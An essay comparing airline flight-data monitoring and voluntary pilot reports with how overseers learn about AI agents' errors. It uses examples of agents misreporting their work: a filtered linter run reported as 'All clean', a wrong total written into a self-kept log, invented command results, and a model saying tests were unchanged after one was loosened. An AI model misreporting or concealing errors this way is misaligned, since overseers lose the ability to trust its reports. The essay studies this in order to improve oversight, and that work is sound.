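# Flight-data recording and self-reports as models for overseeing AI agents

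## Two ways of learning about errors, and why AI agents need both examined

Airlines have two ways of learning about errors in flight. Pilots who have made a mistake or met a hazard can file a voluntary report, usually with some protection from punishment. Airlines also routinely analyse the data that their aircraft record on ordinary flights, looking for departures from safe limits. This is called flight-data monitoring (FDM), or FOQA in the United States. The UK CAA's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013), a handbook from Britain's aviation regulator, dates the regulator's own work on such systems to the 1970s. International standards have required FDM on large airliners since 2005.

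Companies and laboratories now give long tasks to AI agents, which are language models that work through many steps by operating other software. Agents make mistakes too, and the people responsible for these agents have the same two sources of information. Software can record what an agent did, and the agent can give its own account, either unprompted or in answer to a question. Aviation has used both sources together for decades, so it is an obvious model to try, but it is an imperfect one because an agent usually writes much of the record that people use to judge it.

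### An approach flown too fast

NASA ASRS's *The Case of the Unstable Approach* (2003), a bulletin from the American voluntary reporting scheme, reprints a captain's account of an arrival that went slightly wrong. The crew left a holding pattern with instructions to fly at 210 knots. A new controller moved them to the parallel runway, then back to the original one, and told them to keep to 180 knots until they reached a beacon on the approach path. They passed it too fast. The autopilot failed to pick up the radio beam that guides the descent, and the captain took over manually, caught up with what the aircraft was doing at about 500 feet, and landed in the right part of the runway.

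Nothing in the landing would have drawn anyone's attention. But a recorder that stores speed and height will capture the excess speed whether or not the captain reports it, and an airline can set its software to look for it. The UK CAA's *GM2 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* lists high approach speed in the last 90 seconds before touchdown and high approach speed below 500 feet as separate examples. When recorded data cross a limit that the airline has set in advance, the result is an exceedance event.

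Speed data could never supply the rest of the captain's story, which included two runway changes, the feeling of having fallen behind the aircraft, and the wish to oblige very busy controllers. In the debrief, the crew agreed that they should have broken off and started again, and that nobody had called for it. Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite make the general point in *Analysis of event severity of Flight Data Monitoring versus pilots' reporting rate* that a recorder captures what pilots do with the controls, but an analyst can hardly work back from those inputs to the decision behind them.

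The reason for a fast approach determines the remedy. Controllers at busy airports commonly impose speeds to keep traffic spaced, and SKYbrary's *Short Vectoring and Glideslope Interception from Above* gives 160 knots until four miles out as a typical instruction. If the captain was following such an instruction, retraining will fix little. NASA ASRS's *Adjusting to Speed Adjustments* (2015) describes a crew who made the opposite choice. They were told to hold 180 knots to a given point but slowed to 145 two miles before it so as to be stable for landing, and did not tell the tower. On a graph of speed, the two flights look like opposite errors. The crews' accounts are needed to show that both faced the same conflict between the speed the controller had assigned and the need to slow down for landing.

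The UK CAA's handbook tells airlines to decide early whether an event calls for a confidential conversation with the crew. Hurried approaches at busy airports are one example of where this helps. The purpose is to learn about air traffic control, weather, technical problems, awkward procedures and simple lapses.

### A coding agent's run, step by step

An AI agent might finish a programming job and write "all tests pass". We need some terms to explain what that claim is based on.

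Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe an AI agent as a large language model joined to an action layer. The model interprets a goal and turns it into steps; the action layer carries the steps out through tools, memory and outside services. They add that a user who delegates to an agent hands over discretion as well as labour, since the agent also settles how to do the job. A short invented run shows the parts:

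1. A user writes: "Some customers are billed twice in months with 31 days. Fix it and make sure the tests pass."
2. The model writes a few lines of reasoning (the loop over days probably counts the last one twice) and then a request to open the billing file. Software around the model opens the file and hands back its contents.
3. The model writes a request to change one line, and the software changes it.
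4. The model requests a run of the project's 42 tests. The output comes back: 41 passed, one failed, in the code for refunds.
5. The model reasons that refunds have nothing to do with the bug, and requests a run of the 12 billing tests alone. All 12 pass.
6. The model writes to the user: "I fixed the double billing. All tests pass."

Each request in steps 2 to 5 is a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises and executes. The reasoning before a call or an answer is the chain of thought. Step 6 is the final message, which is the only part many users read. The transcript is the whole sequence, from the instruction to the end of the final message.

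The meaning of "transcript" varies a little. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of an attempt, including the reasoning. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists the typical contents as the instruction, the agent's commentary, the tool calls and their outputs. So when people say they read the transcript, it doesn't necessarily mean they read the chain of thought.

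Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. Nothing written in the transcript can establish the outcome. An agent that books flights may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. An outcome check here means looking in the database rather than relying on the agent's claim.

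### Who produces the evidence

A flight recorder is separate from the captain, so the recorded airspeed stays the same even if the captain writes a misleading report or none at all. The records in the billing run are much less independent. The same model wrote both the final message and the chain of thought, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a captain and a recorder. The test output comes from outside the model, but the model chose which tests to run, and a reader who saw only step 5 would find the final message confirmed.

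The same weakness appears in less obvious places in real runs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code-checking tool through a command that kept only the summary lines of its output. The remaining line gave the number of files checked and said that the tool had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The tool can print the same summary line when it has found faults, and the agent's command had discarded the part of the genuine output that would have shown the error.

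Sometimes the agent writes the log as well. In another of their cases, an agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported that the total had gone from six to fourteen. It also wrote the wrong total in a file that tracked the state of the project. Agents that resume long jobs in a fresh session depend on such notes, so a later agent (or a person) could have taken the figure in the file for an independent record, when the first agent had only repeated its own mistake. Software outside the agent's control can keep a better record of the agent's tool calls and their effects. Here, "action log" means a record kept that way. Anything an agent says about its own conduct is a self-report, including a file called "log" that it fills in itself.

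An AI agent's transcript may contain several pages of stated reasons for its actions, while a quick access recorder, the device whose data airlines download for routine monitoring, stores none of a pilot's reasons. If the chain of thought reliably showed why an agent acted as it did, overseers could learn from every run what airlines have to ask the crew in confidence. Its reliability has to be established with evidence and shouldn't be assumed just because the text reads like thinking.

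### Four questions to put to any record

Because the sources of evidence about an agent overlap, a record's label ("log", "report", "trace") is a poor guide to its worth. We can judge a record better by asking who writes it, who can alter it, who reads it, and what it leaves out.

A transcript has several authors, so it is hard to tell who wrote a given message. Transluce, whose software stores and displays agent transcripts, divides the messages among four roles: system, user, assistant and tool. Only the assistant's messages are supposed to come from the model, but some of them may not. Apache SkyWalking, a set of open-source monitoring tools, has a separate category for entries that the surrounding program generated but that appear under the assistant's role, such as a notice of a lost connection. It never counts these as the agent's output. It also separately labels the instructions and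 reminders that the program inserts into the model's input, which the user may never have seen.

Someone can alter a record by editing it afterwards, by filtering data before they reach it, as the code-checking command did, or by stopping the recording altogether. Even in aviation, the separation between crew and recorder depends partly on rules. The captain of a commercial flight must ensure that nobody switches off the flight recorders in the air or deliberately erases the recordings after a reportable incident. Whether an AI agent can alter its log depends on its permissions. An agent that can run any command on the machine where its log is stored can, in principle, change the log.

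A record is useful only if someone reads it, and transcripts are long. The AI Security Institute collected 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises in one study, many with transcripts the length of a novel. Final messages are short and get read, so, as Yang and colleagues find, the agent's report often becomes the main account of what happened for both developers and the next agent. Who reads a report can also affect what the writer includes. Airlines have a gatekeeper, a trusted person who links flight data to a named crew and may speak to them in confidence, and pilots have reason to tell a gatekeeper things they would keep from a manager.

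Each kind of record leaves out something different. Flight data don't show why the crew acted as they did. An agent's final message can omit the assumptions and shortcuts behind its result, and Passi and Singh warn that these may not be visible in the result either. Even a complete transcript shows the effects of the agent's work only through what its tools returned, so the transcript of the billing run has no evidence on whether customers are still charged twice.

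### Concealed, unmentioned and unnoticed errors

"The agent didn't report the error" can describe three different situations, and the billing run, with small changes, can illustrate each of them.

Suppose that after step 4 the chain of thought had read: "One test fails, but the user wants a clean result, so I will leave it out." The final message, "All tests pass", would then conceal an error. Concealment requires both a sign that the agent registered the problem and an account that hides or contradicts it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) applies a similar test, classing a run as fabrication if the agent registered that a tool call had failed and knowingly presented it as successful. The paper also classes a run as fabrication if the agent invents the result of a command that it claims to have run but that appears nowhere in the transcript. In this second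 case, comparing the claim with the record of tool calls is enough to expose it.

An agent can leave out an error without saying anything false. If step 6 had read "I fixed the double billing, and the billing tests pass", every word would be true and the user would still not know about the refund test. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) looks for a more alarming version, in which an agent runs a destructive command and never mentions it in its final message. The agent may have thought the command was irrelevant, or it may have been keeping the message short. It might well disclose the command if asked directly, whereas an agent that is concealing something has already given one false account.

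The line between the two isn't always clear. In a test case from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 had to check educational software and write to the person who would release it to 40,000 students. An earlier change had loosened a failing test so that it accepted a wrong answer along with the right one. The model noticed this, but then wrote that neither the tests nor the solution file had been changed. The sentence could be read narrowly to mean that the model itself had edited nothing, but the person deciding on the release is unlikely to have read it that way. By the definition above, this looks like concealment, though the published account doesn't rule out careless wording.

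When an agent doesn't notice an error, its report can be sincere and wrong. If all 42 tests had passed in step 4 but the new line of code failed in February, a month that none of the tests covered, even a fully candid report would not have revealed the error. Agents are prone to this when they write their own tests because, as *Multi-step SWE* (2026) puts it, such tests encode the agent's reading of the specification and so confirm a misreading. Tests written by other people can also miss errors. One agent in that study built a program for laying out web pages that passed every test the agent could see but got the size of one class of element wrong. Two of the visible tests covered that kind of layout, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counted 184 faulty pieces of work for which the agent claimed success after the last test run passed. In 93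 of them, that run was the project's own test suite.

Pilots also make errors they don't notice, and one case shows what flight data and self-reports can each contribute. *Case studies of flight data monitoring (FDM) programs*, from the American business-aviation association NBAA, describes an operator whose data showed nine approaches in four months that were too low in the last 200 feet. Company rules required pilots to report events they knew or thought they had triggered, but nobody had reported any of these. One pilot had been in the crew on seven of the nine. The data did not show who was at the controls, so the gatekeeper called him. The pilot, who had flown for 38 years, remembered none of the events. He looked up the flights and found that he had been at the controls on all seven, but he still could not explain why the approaches were low.

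He worked out the cause a few days later, while flying an approach to his home airfield. In clear weather he habitually followed the electronic descent path to about 500 feet and then switched to the guidance lights beside the runway, which mark a slightly lower path. The recorder had detected an error that he could not have reported, but finding the cause required his knowledge of how he flew.

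## How flight-data monitoring works without the crew's cooperation

The operator in that case learned about its low approaches without any pilot noticing or admitting them. But people take part at every step of FDM, and their choices determine what the software can find and what happens afterwards. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the whole process. The FAA still lists it as active guidance.

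### From the sensors to the safety office

Sensors throughout the aircraft measure quantities such as airspeed, engine power and the position of the flaps. Without any action by the pilots, an onboard unit collects the readings, typically one per second for each quantity, puts them into a standard format and passes them to the recorders.

The law requires airliners to carry a crash recorder, officially called the flight data recorder, which can withstand an accident. It typically holds data from the last 25 hours of flight, according to a report by US congressional auditors reprinted in Flight Safety Digest's *Aviation Safety* (1998). Investigators use this data to reconstruct accidents and serious incidents. The quick access recorder stores its data on a card or in memory that mechanics can easily reach, and some models record over 2,000 quantities, many of them more often than the crash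 recorder does.

Some airlines take their monitoring data straight from the crash recorder, so flight-data monitoring (FDM) differs from accident investigation mainly in how people use the recordings. Investigators study a flight known to have gone wrong, while airlines use FDM to search large numbers of flights that ended normally for ones that came closer to trouble than anyone realised.

Mechanics usually swap the card during overnight maintenance, so FDM can't warn a crew during the flight. In 2004 the FAA gave the interval between swaps as 3 to 20 days and described wireless transmission as an emerging alternative. An airline that leaves a card in too long may lose data when the card fills up.

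At the airline's safety office, software scans the data for events. An event definition specifies the quantities to compare and the limit for each. It often includes a range of heights, and a minimum duration so that a momentary blip doesn't count. Most airlines set more than one limit to grade how severe an event was. In the FAA's example, the software counts every flight that banks beyond 45 degrees, and the airline follows the trend. A bank of 60 degrees belongs to a higher severity level and may lead to a conversation with the crew.

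### One unstable approach

An approach is unstable if the aircraft nears the runway too fast, descends too steeply or isn't yet set up for landing. The FAA's circular lists sample events for detecting such approaches. It leaves most limits blank because they depend on the aircraft and the airline's procedures, but it gives figures for descent rate and for the height by which the aircraft must be ready to land.

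The last column below describes an invented flight with a reference speed (the landing speed for its weight) of 135 knots. Its airline allows up to 15 knots above that.

| Event | Limit in the FAA's guidance | Invented flight |
|---|---|---|
| High descent rate | More than 1,000 feet per minute on approach | 1,150 feet per minute at 800 feet |
| Approach speed high | Below 1,000 feet, reference speed plus a margin that the airline sets | 158 knots at 700 feet, against a limit of 150 |
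| Late landing configuration | Landing gear and flaps not in position at 500 feet | Flaps reach the landing position at 430 feet |
| Operation above glideslope | Deviation from the descent beam greater than the airline allows | Within the limit |

The software flags three events, and an analyst then has to decide whether they are real. A sensor may have failed, or someone may have forgotten to update the software after a change to the aircraft. The analyst also has to check values that no sensor measures directly, such as height above the runway, which the software calculates from the elevation at which the aircraft touched down.

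Accurate readings can still be misleading. An aircraft that switches to a parallel runway late in its approach will move far from the radio beam it was following, so the software will report a large deviation even though the crew intended the move. The FAA tells airlines to discard such an event as invalid.

The events on the invented flight pass this check, so a monitoring team that includes pilots considers what to do about them. Most airlines' rules require a crew to abandon an unstable approach and try again. But crews continue 97% of unstable approaches to landing, according to industry data in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), a report by the NTSB, America's accident investigator. An airline that sees this pattern in its own data has a problem with its rule or its training that talking to one captain won't solve.

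The FAA considers combined data from many flights more useful than data from single flights for finding the causes of recurring problems. If aircraft of every type descend too fast at one airport, the arrival route may be at fault. If only one type does, the airline might look at how it trains crews for that type.

### The gatekeeper's phone call

The software hides the crew's names early in the process. Only the gatekeeper can recover them, and only for a limited time. The gatekeeper is typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, and must agree before anyone contacts a crew.

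The FAA's sample plan for an airline gives the safety office seven working days to review new data. The airline then permanently removes the identifying details, so nobody can ask the crew about the flight. This protects pilots, but it leaves little time to learn why something happened.

Suppose the gatekeeper reaches the captain of the invented flight in time. The captain explains that a controller kept the aircraft high until late in the approach, so the crew hurried to descend. The airline might train crews for this situation, change its procedure, or raise the matter with air traffic control. It would watch later data to see whether such approaches became less common.

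Analysts can sometimes partly explain a problem without speaking to the crew. AeroSafety World's *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* (2008) describes a joint study by the FAA and airlines of unexplained terrain warnings near several American airports in the mountains. Flight data showed where the warnings clustered. The analysts added radar tracks and found that at least six aircraft arriving at one airport on a single day had dropped below the minimum altitude for radar guidance. Controllers had ordered very sharp turns and given some flights a high rate of descent. The analysts were still working out the reasons, but by combining two independent records they had found a likely contributor outside the cockpit.

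### What the law requires and protects

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, has required airlines to run FDM on aeroplanes heavier than 27,000 kg since 1 January 2005. This covers every Boeing and Airbus airliner. European Union rules set the same requirement, and also require the programme to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data.

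FDM is voluntary in the United States. An airline may run a programme without the FAA's approval, but if the FAA approves it, the agency promises not to use the data in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for deliberate or criminal acts. In return, the airline must share summary data and act on what it finds. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline ignores a dangerous trend.

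That promise binds only the regulator. Protection from the employer comes from company policy, usually backed by an agreement with the pilots' union. In the FAA's sample plan, the airline pledges never to discipline a pilot because of FDM data. Lawsuits are another risk, and when the congressional auditors reported in 1997, airlines were still asking courts case by case to keep the data out of civil suits.

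Pilots and airline managers took these risks seriously. In 1997 only four American airlines had a programme, compared with about 33 airlines elsewhere, and the auditors named unresolved data protection as the main obstacle. By 2008, after the FAA had put protections in place, AeroSafety World reported that twenty American airlines had one. So FDM doesn't need the crew's cooperation on a particular flight, but in practice it needs the consent of pilots as a group, who had no reason to accept a recorder that could end their careers.

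The exception for deliberate acts is hard to apply because flight data rarely show whether a pilot meant to break a rule. One accident shows how much investigators can learn from the recordings alone.

### The take-offs before Bedford

On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire. All seven people on board died. The crew had tried to take off with the gust lock on, a device that holds the rudder, elevators and ailerons still so that wind can't damage them while the aircraft is parked. The manufacturer's checklist requires pilots to move these controls before take-off, which would have revealed the problem at once, but the crew skipped this check.

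The jet's quick access recorder held 303 hours of data covering 176 take-offs, including the last. The same two pilots had flown all of them over nine months. The NTSB counted a check as complete if all three controls moved through their full range, and as partial if one or two did. It found 2 complete checks and 16 partial ones. On the other 158 take-offs, none of the three controls had moved through its full range. The NTSB's report gives the share of the previous 175 take-offs without a complete check as 98%. (The exact figure is 173 out of 175, or nearly 99%.)

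The crash recorder alone would have provided much weaker evidence. Its 25 hours would have covered only about 14 flights, at this aircraft's average of 1.7 recorded hours per take-off. Investigators might have suspected a habit, but they couldn't have shown that it went back nine months.

The longer record also helped investigators interpret the accident. On each of the 20 previous take-offs, the crew had pushed the power levers smoothly forward to about 30 degrees, as measured at the engine. This time the levers stopped at about 17.5 degrees. The NTSB concluded that the levers had hit a mechanism that restricts engine power while the gust lock is on.

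Before the accident, the operator had no way of detecting the habit. It had passed safety audits in 2010 and 2012, but no flights were scheduled during the 2012 audit, so the auditor didn't watch one. The NTSB doubted that watching a flight would have revealed how often this crew departed from procedure. One of the two pilots was the chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that crews followed procedures.

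In its manual, the company told staff to report hazards openly and promised to investigate without punishment, but it also warned that wilful disregard of procedures could lead to dismissal. A pilot who reported the missing checks would have been admitting to something he could be fired for.

The aircraft had been recording the evidence, but nobody was looking at it because the operator had no FDM programme. Even a programme might have missed the habit of skipping control checks, because someone would first have had to think of looking for it. The FAA's sample list has about 60 events, from excessive engine power on the ground to reverse thrust at low speed, and none detects a missing control check.

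The NTSB pointed out that such a search is fairly simple to write, and asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to run one on existing data from other operators. The NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance with Manufacturer-Required Flight Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) found that of 143,756 business flights between 2013 and 2015, 15% began with only a partial check and 2% "without a full, valid check". The quoted phrase could also describe a partial check, but it presumably means that the 2% had no usable check at all. The Bedford crew skipped the check exceptionally often, but many other crews skipped at least part of it.

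### What flight data leave out

The NTSB inferred from the repetition that the Bedford crew's omission was intentional. This seems reasonable, since two experienced pilots are unlikely to forget the same check before 173 of 175 take-offs. But the NTSB couldn't tell whether they consciously skipped it on the last night, or why they had stopped doing it. Its best explanation was that they had drifted gradually, because the check had never found anything wrong and the two nearly always flew together, with nobody else to remind them of the standard. Neither pilot survived, so that explanation comes from research on other crews.

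The NBAA's study had the same difficulty for a different reason. The magazine Flying notes that the causes of the missing checks remain unknown, largely because the data were anonymous. Although the crews were alive, nobody could identify them to ask about the checks.

Misunderstandings are just as hard to see. At Bedford, flight data show when the power levers stopped and when the crew braked, but only the cockpit voice recorder, which picked up the captain's words "lock is on", showed the NTSB that he had recognised the problem. Routine monitoring uses readings from the aircraft's systems and leaves out what the crew say. The recordings don't show tiredness either. Investigators found no sign that the Bedford crew were fatigued, but they based this on the pilots' recent activities.

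Airlines sometimes try to infer a reason from the data. The FAA's sample list includes an event called "ATC (air traffic control) Go Around", which triggers when a crew abandons an approach and no other event has occurred. This suggests that a controller told them to. That inference will often be correct, but a crew that breaks off because the captain feels unready, or because someone in the cabin has stood up, would produce the same data.

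An airline will also miss any deviation for which it has no event. Statistical analysis can help. The software takes a standard measurement from every flight, such as the highest speed on final approach, and plots the results so that unusual flights stand out even if they broke no limit. Someone still has to choose the measurement, and the aircraft has to record it. The FAA warns, for example, that some aircraft don't record the trim setting, one of the things that can set off the take-off warning horn.

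Looking for unusual flights would have worked badly for the Bedford jet. Its operator had one aircraft and one regular crew, and the two flights with a complete check were the unusual ones. An analyst would have needed to compare the flights with the manufacturer's checklist or other operators' data to recognise the omission as a problem.

### Who controls the record

The crew doesn't write the recorded data, but the airline decides which events the software looks for. Two airlines with identical recordings can report very different numbers of events if one allows 10 knots above the reference speed and the other allows 20.

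Crews have little opportunity to alter the data. More common problems are faulty sensors, lost memory cards and changes to the event definitions. The FAA warns that if an airline changes a definition, it may no longer be able to compare this year's figures with last year's. A looser limit could then make safety appear to improve when it hasn't.

The airline also decides who reads the data. In the United States, its staff normally brief the FAA on trends every quarter without handing over recordings. According to AeroSafety World, the national programme that studied the terrain warnings also left the original data with the airlines and received only anonymous summaries. This arrangement helped persuade pilots and airlines to take part, but it also means that outsiders have to trust the airline's account of its own flights, much as the public has to trust a company that keeps the logs of its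 own AI agents.

If the Bedford operator had kept all its monitoring in-house, its two pilots would have been monitoring themselves. The NTSB pointed instead to C-FOQA Centerline, a voluntary scheme that collects data from many business operators. An analyst in such a scheme can compare a two-pilot company's flights with those of crews who have never met either pilot.

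## What pilots report, and what they leave out

American pilots can report errors and hazards through two voluntary programs. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which accepts reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which the airline, the FAA and usually a union review reports together.

### Why NASA receives the reports

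In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of the airport, killing all 92 people on board. According to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, United Airlines then disclosed that the wording of approach clearances had confused some of its own crews and that it had told the FAA about the problem. Linda Connell of ASRS says the FAA replied that it didn't know what to do with the information.

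The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) traces ASRS to a scheme that the FAA opened on 30 April 1975. Six months later, the FAA had received no reports. Pilots who used the scheme would have been reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting and asked NASA to act as a third party. ASRS opened in 1976.

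Reports now go to NASA, where analysts remove the identifying details, look for hazards that call for an alert, and add anonymous accounts to a public database. General Aviation News (2012) found that most entries lacked even the airport and the type of aircraft.

Pilots who file a report get confidentiality and limited immunity from enforcement, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021). To qualify for immunity, they must file within 10 days, and the error must have been inadvertent. Because NASA won't reveal who filed, immunity is useful mainly when the FAA hears of the mistake from someone else, such as a controller. The protections don't cover accidents or certain crimes. If a pilot reports an accident, NASA forwards the report to the FAA and the NTSB.

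People filed about 60,000 reports a year in the early 2010s, 62% of them related to airlines. By 2025, AOPA put the figure at 100,000 a year. We can't tell from the increase whether flying has become more dangerous, since it could equally have happened because there were more flights or because people were more willing to file reports.

Because NASA removes identifying details from pilots' reports, an outside analyst can't match a report with the recording of the same flight. An airline that runs its own reporting scheme can keep that link.

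### How a review committee decides

The FAA circular *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), which gives the rules for these schemes, describes what happens to a report. Suppose a captain misheard an altitude and climbed too high. The captain sends an account to the airline's ASAP manager, who logs it and passes it to an event review committee. The committee consists of an airline manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector. They may interview the crew before deciding whether to accept the report and what, if anything, to do about the problem. Committees usually meet monthly to review pilots' reports, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

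The members decide by consensus, which means that each must find a decision acceptable, though not necessarily the best one. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's inspector decides alone whether to accept the report.

An accepted report protects the captain from FAA action. The committee may still ask for training or counselling, which the airline should keep out of the captain's personnel file. A captain who refuses to complete it loses the protection. The airline can't use an accepted report as grounds for discipline, but it can act on information it obtained independently.

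The committee must exclude reports of intentional or reckless conduct and of events outside the employee's job. It must also exclude reports that appear to involve criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification, which the industry calls the "Big Five". It may reject a report if the employee has repeated a violation that the committee dealt with before.

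How much a pilot loses when a report is excluded depends on the reason. If the report involves one of the Big Five, the FAA can use all of it as evidence, and the airline can use it to discipline the pilot. If the committee excludes a report because the pilot knowingly broke some other rule, the FAA may use only basic facts from it, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, but it can still use them to start its own investigation.

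In one of the FAA's examples, a first officer claimed to have inspected the aircraft's exterior before a flight, but he hadn't checked the top of the wing for ice. The flight ended in an emergency landing. A flight recorder can't show whether a pilot looked at the wing, so before the trouble started only the first officer could have revealed the omission. Yet the FAA says a committee should exclude his report, because he disregarded safety intentionally. The protection probably wouldn't have covered the Bedford crew's habit of skipping the control check either.

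One pilot's report can also put pressure on a colleague to file, which makes the second report only partly voluntary. If the captain's report suggests that the first officer also broke a rule, the committee can invite the first officer to file. A first officer who is invited but misses the deadline faces an FAA investigation.

Deciding what counts as intentional has caused trouble. In January 2006 in El Paso, Texas, a contract mechanic died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots reported the accident within 24 hours, and the committee found no intentional disregard for safety and accepted their report. An FAA inspector disagreed and complained to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. Its 2009 report, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program*, says that the FAA's member of the committee had once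 flown for the pilots' airline and later gave the airline confidential information about the complaint.

The auditors thought ASAP should not accept accident reports at all. Its purpose is to bring in information that would otherwise stay hidden, and the FAA and the NTSB investigate accidents anyway. This seems right for the facts of an accident, though a protected account might still add something about the crew's reasoning. The FAA's 2020 circular defines intentional conduct more clearly, requiring that the person knew the act was prohibited. The committee still has to work out what a pilot knew, often from that pilot's own account.

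### When the report is the only evidence

A report is sole-source if all the available evidence that the event happened depends on it. Two pilots can each file a sole-source report about the same event. The committee must ignore lateness when it judges a sole-source report, though it may count lateness against other reports. Presumably this is because rejecting sole-source reports would discourage pilots from supplying information that nobody else has.

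Without this exception, pilots would have the strongest incentive to report when the authority least needs their report, because immunity helps them most when someone else may have seen the mistake.

There seems to be no published official count of the incidents that the FAA learns about only through these reports, and the best available figure is second-hand. InvestigateWest, a nonprofit news organisation, wrote that FAA officials had told congressional investigators that they would not otherwise know about 95% of the incidents revealed through ASRS and the related airline system. If that is roughly right, pilots don't file reports only as insurance after a controller has caught them, although they may often be unsure who noticed the incident.

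But the 95% can include incidents that left a trace in flight data. American airlines normally keep their recordings in-house, so an approach could trigger an exceedance event at the airline and still be unknown to the FAA. The FAA's examples of independent evidence are hotline complaints, controllers' reports, and incident and accident reports, not flight data.

Some reports describe problems that flight data would not reveal, such as the confusion at United over approach clearances. When a crew misunderstands a clearance but realises in time, the aircraft does nothing unusual. If the crew descends too early, the data shows the descent but not the words that caused it.

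A 2010 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes another case, in which a review of ASRS reports identified a risk of mid-air collisions near a parachuting centre's drop zone at Minden-Tahoe airport in Nevada. The drop zone was then moved. An aircraft's recorder stores that aircraft's own movements, so a flight that passes too close to parachutists without swerving looks normal in the data. According to NASA, the FAA also used findings from ASRS reports about the content and layout of crews' checklists in its guidance. FDM software can't detect that a pilot lost their place on a badly designed page and then found it again.

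### One airline's recorded events

These cases show that pilots report things that recorders miss. Nichanian and colleagues at Cranfield University studied how often pilots report what the recorder does catch. They took 3,702 exceedance events from 123,140 flights that a major European airline flew between June 2019 and May 2021, and checked whether a pilot had filed a safety report about each event. Pilots had reported 398 of the events, or 10.75%.

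The airline sorted the events by the kind of accident they might lead to. For example, fast approaches and long landings could lead to a runway excursion, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of a runway.

| Possible accident | Recorded events | Events with a pilot's report | Share reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mid-air collision | 173 | 93 | 53.8% |
| Flight into terrain | 307 | 55 | 17.9% |
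| Loss of control | 895 | 149 | 16.6% |
| Runway excursion | 2,327 | 101 | 4.3% |
| All | 3,702 | 398 | 10.75% |

Runway-excursion precursors had the highest average severity and the lowest reporting rate. They made up 63% of the events but only 25% of the reported ones. An airline that relied on its pilots' reports would have badly misjudged its risks.

The high rate for mid-air collisions is less impressive than it looks, because pilots must report some of these events. When two aircraft come too close, a collision-avoidance system may order a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot has to report such an order. Reports of altitude deviations, the other type of event in this category, are optional. Before the pandemic, mandatory events made up 49% of the category, or about 63 of 128 events, and pilots filed 71 reports. If they filed all the mandatory ones, they reported only about 8 of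 the remaining 65 events, or 12%. That would be close to the average for the whole airline. (The true rate for altitude deviations would be higher if pilots missed some mandatory reports.)

The airline's software also gave each event a severity score. A terrain warning that demands an immediate climb always scores 100, while an event such as flying too fast scores more the further the aircraft goes over the limit. Pilots reported:

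- 13.7% of events that scored below 25 (134 of 982)
- 5.6% of those from 25 to 49 (89 of 1,581)
- 11.2% of those from 50 to 74 (67 of 596)
- 19.9% of those at 75 or above (108 of 543)

Pilots were most likely to report the most severe events, but they still left four out of five of those unreported. Nichanian and colleagues attribute the unexpectedly high rate in the lowest severity band to the mid-air-collision events, which had fairly low scores and included the mandatory reports. They don't publish the figures needed to check this, but it is arithmetically possible. If every event in that category had scored below 25, removing them would cut the lowest band's rate to 5.1% (41 of 809), and the reporting rate would then rise steadily with severity.

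The software uses a different formula to score each type of event, so a score of 60 for a steep descent may not represent the same danger as a 60 for a long landing.

One of the paper's negative findings also looks wrong. Crews reported 15.9% of long-haul events and 9.6% of short-haul events. The paper calls this difference statistically insignificant, but a standard chi-square test on the published counts gives a value of about 23, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The two fleets may have had different mixes of events, but the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the type of operation makes no difference to reporting.

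### What the table can't count

An error may appear in the flight data, in a pilot's report, in both or in neither. The Cranfield figures cover only two of these four cases.

| | Pilot filed a report | Pilot filed no report |
|---|---|---|
| **Software recorded an event** | 398 | 3,304 |
| **Software recorded no event** | Not counted | Not counted |

The researchers started from recorded events and looked for matching reports, so they couldn't count a misunderstood clearance that a pilot reported but the software didn't flag. An analyst can at best estimate the number of errors missing from both sources.

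Pilots reported 10.75% of recorded events, but because of the empty row, we don't know what share of reported errors the recorder caught. If pilots at this airline had also filed 1,600 reports about errors with no recorded event, the recorder would have caught 398 of 1,998 reported errors, or 20%. If they had filed only 40 such reports, it would have caught 91%. The published figures are compatible with either case, so we can't use them to tell which source is more complete.

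Some of the 3,304 events in the top right may have been harmless deviations or the result of bad weather, rather than errors that pilots hid. The 398 reports may not all admit errors, either. The researchers knew only whether a report existed, so a pilot could have written about gusty wind without mentioning a mistake in handling it.

The top row may also be incomplete. *What can we learn from severity index on flight data monitoring* (2023) covers 123,140 flights at an international airline over the same months and counts 4,761 events. The two papers almost certainly use the same data, which would make the 3,702 events a selection from a longer list.

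### Why pilots stay silent

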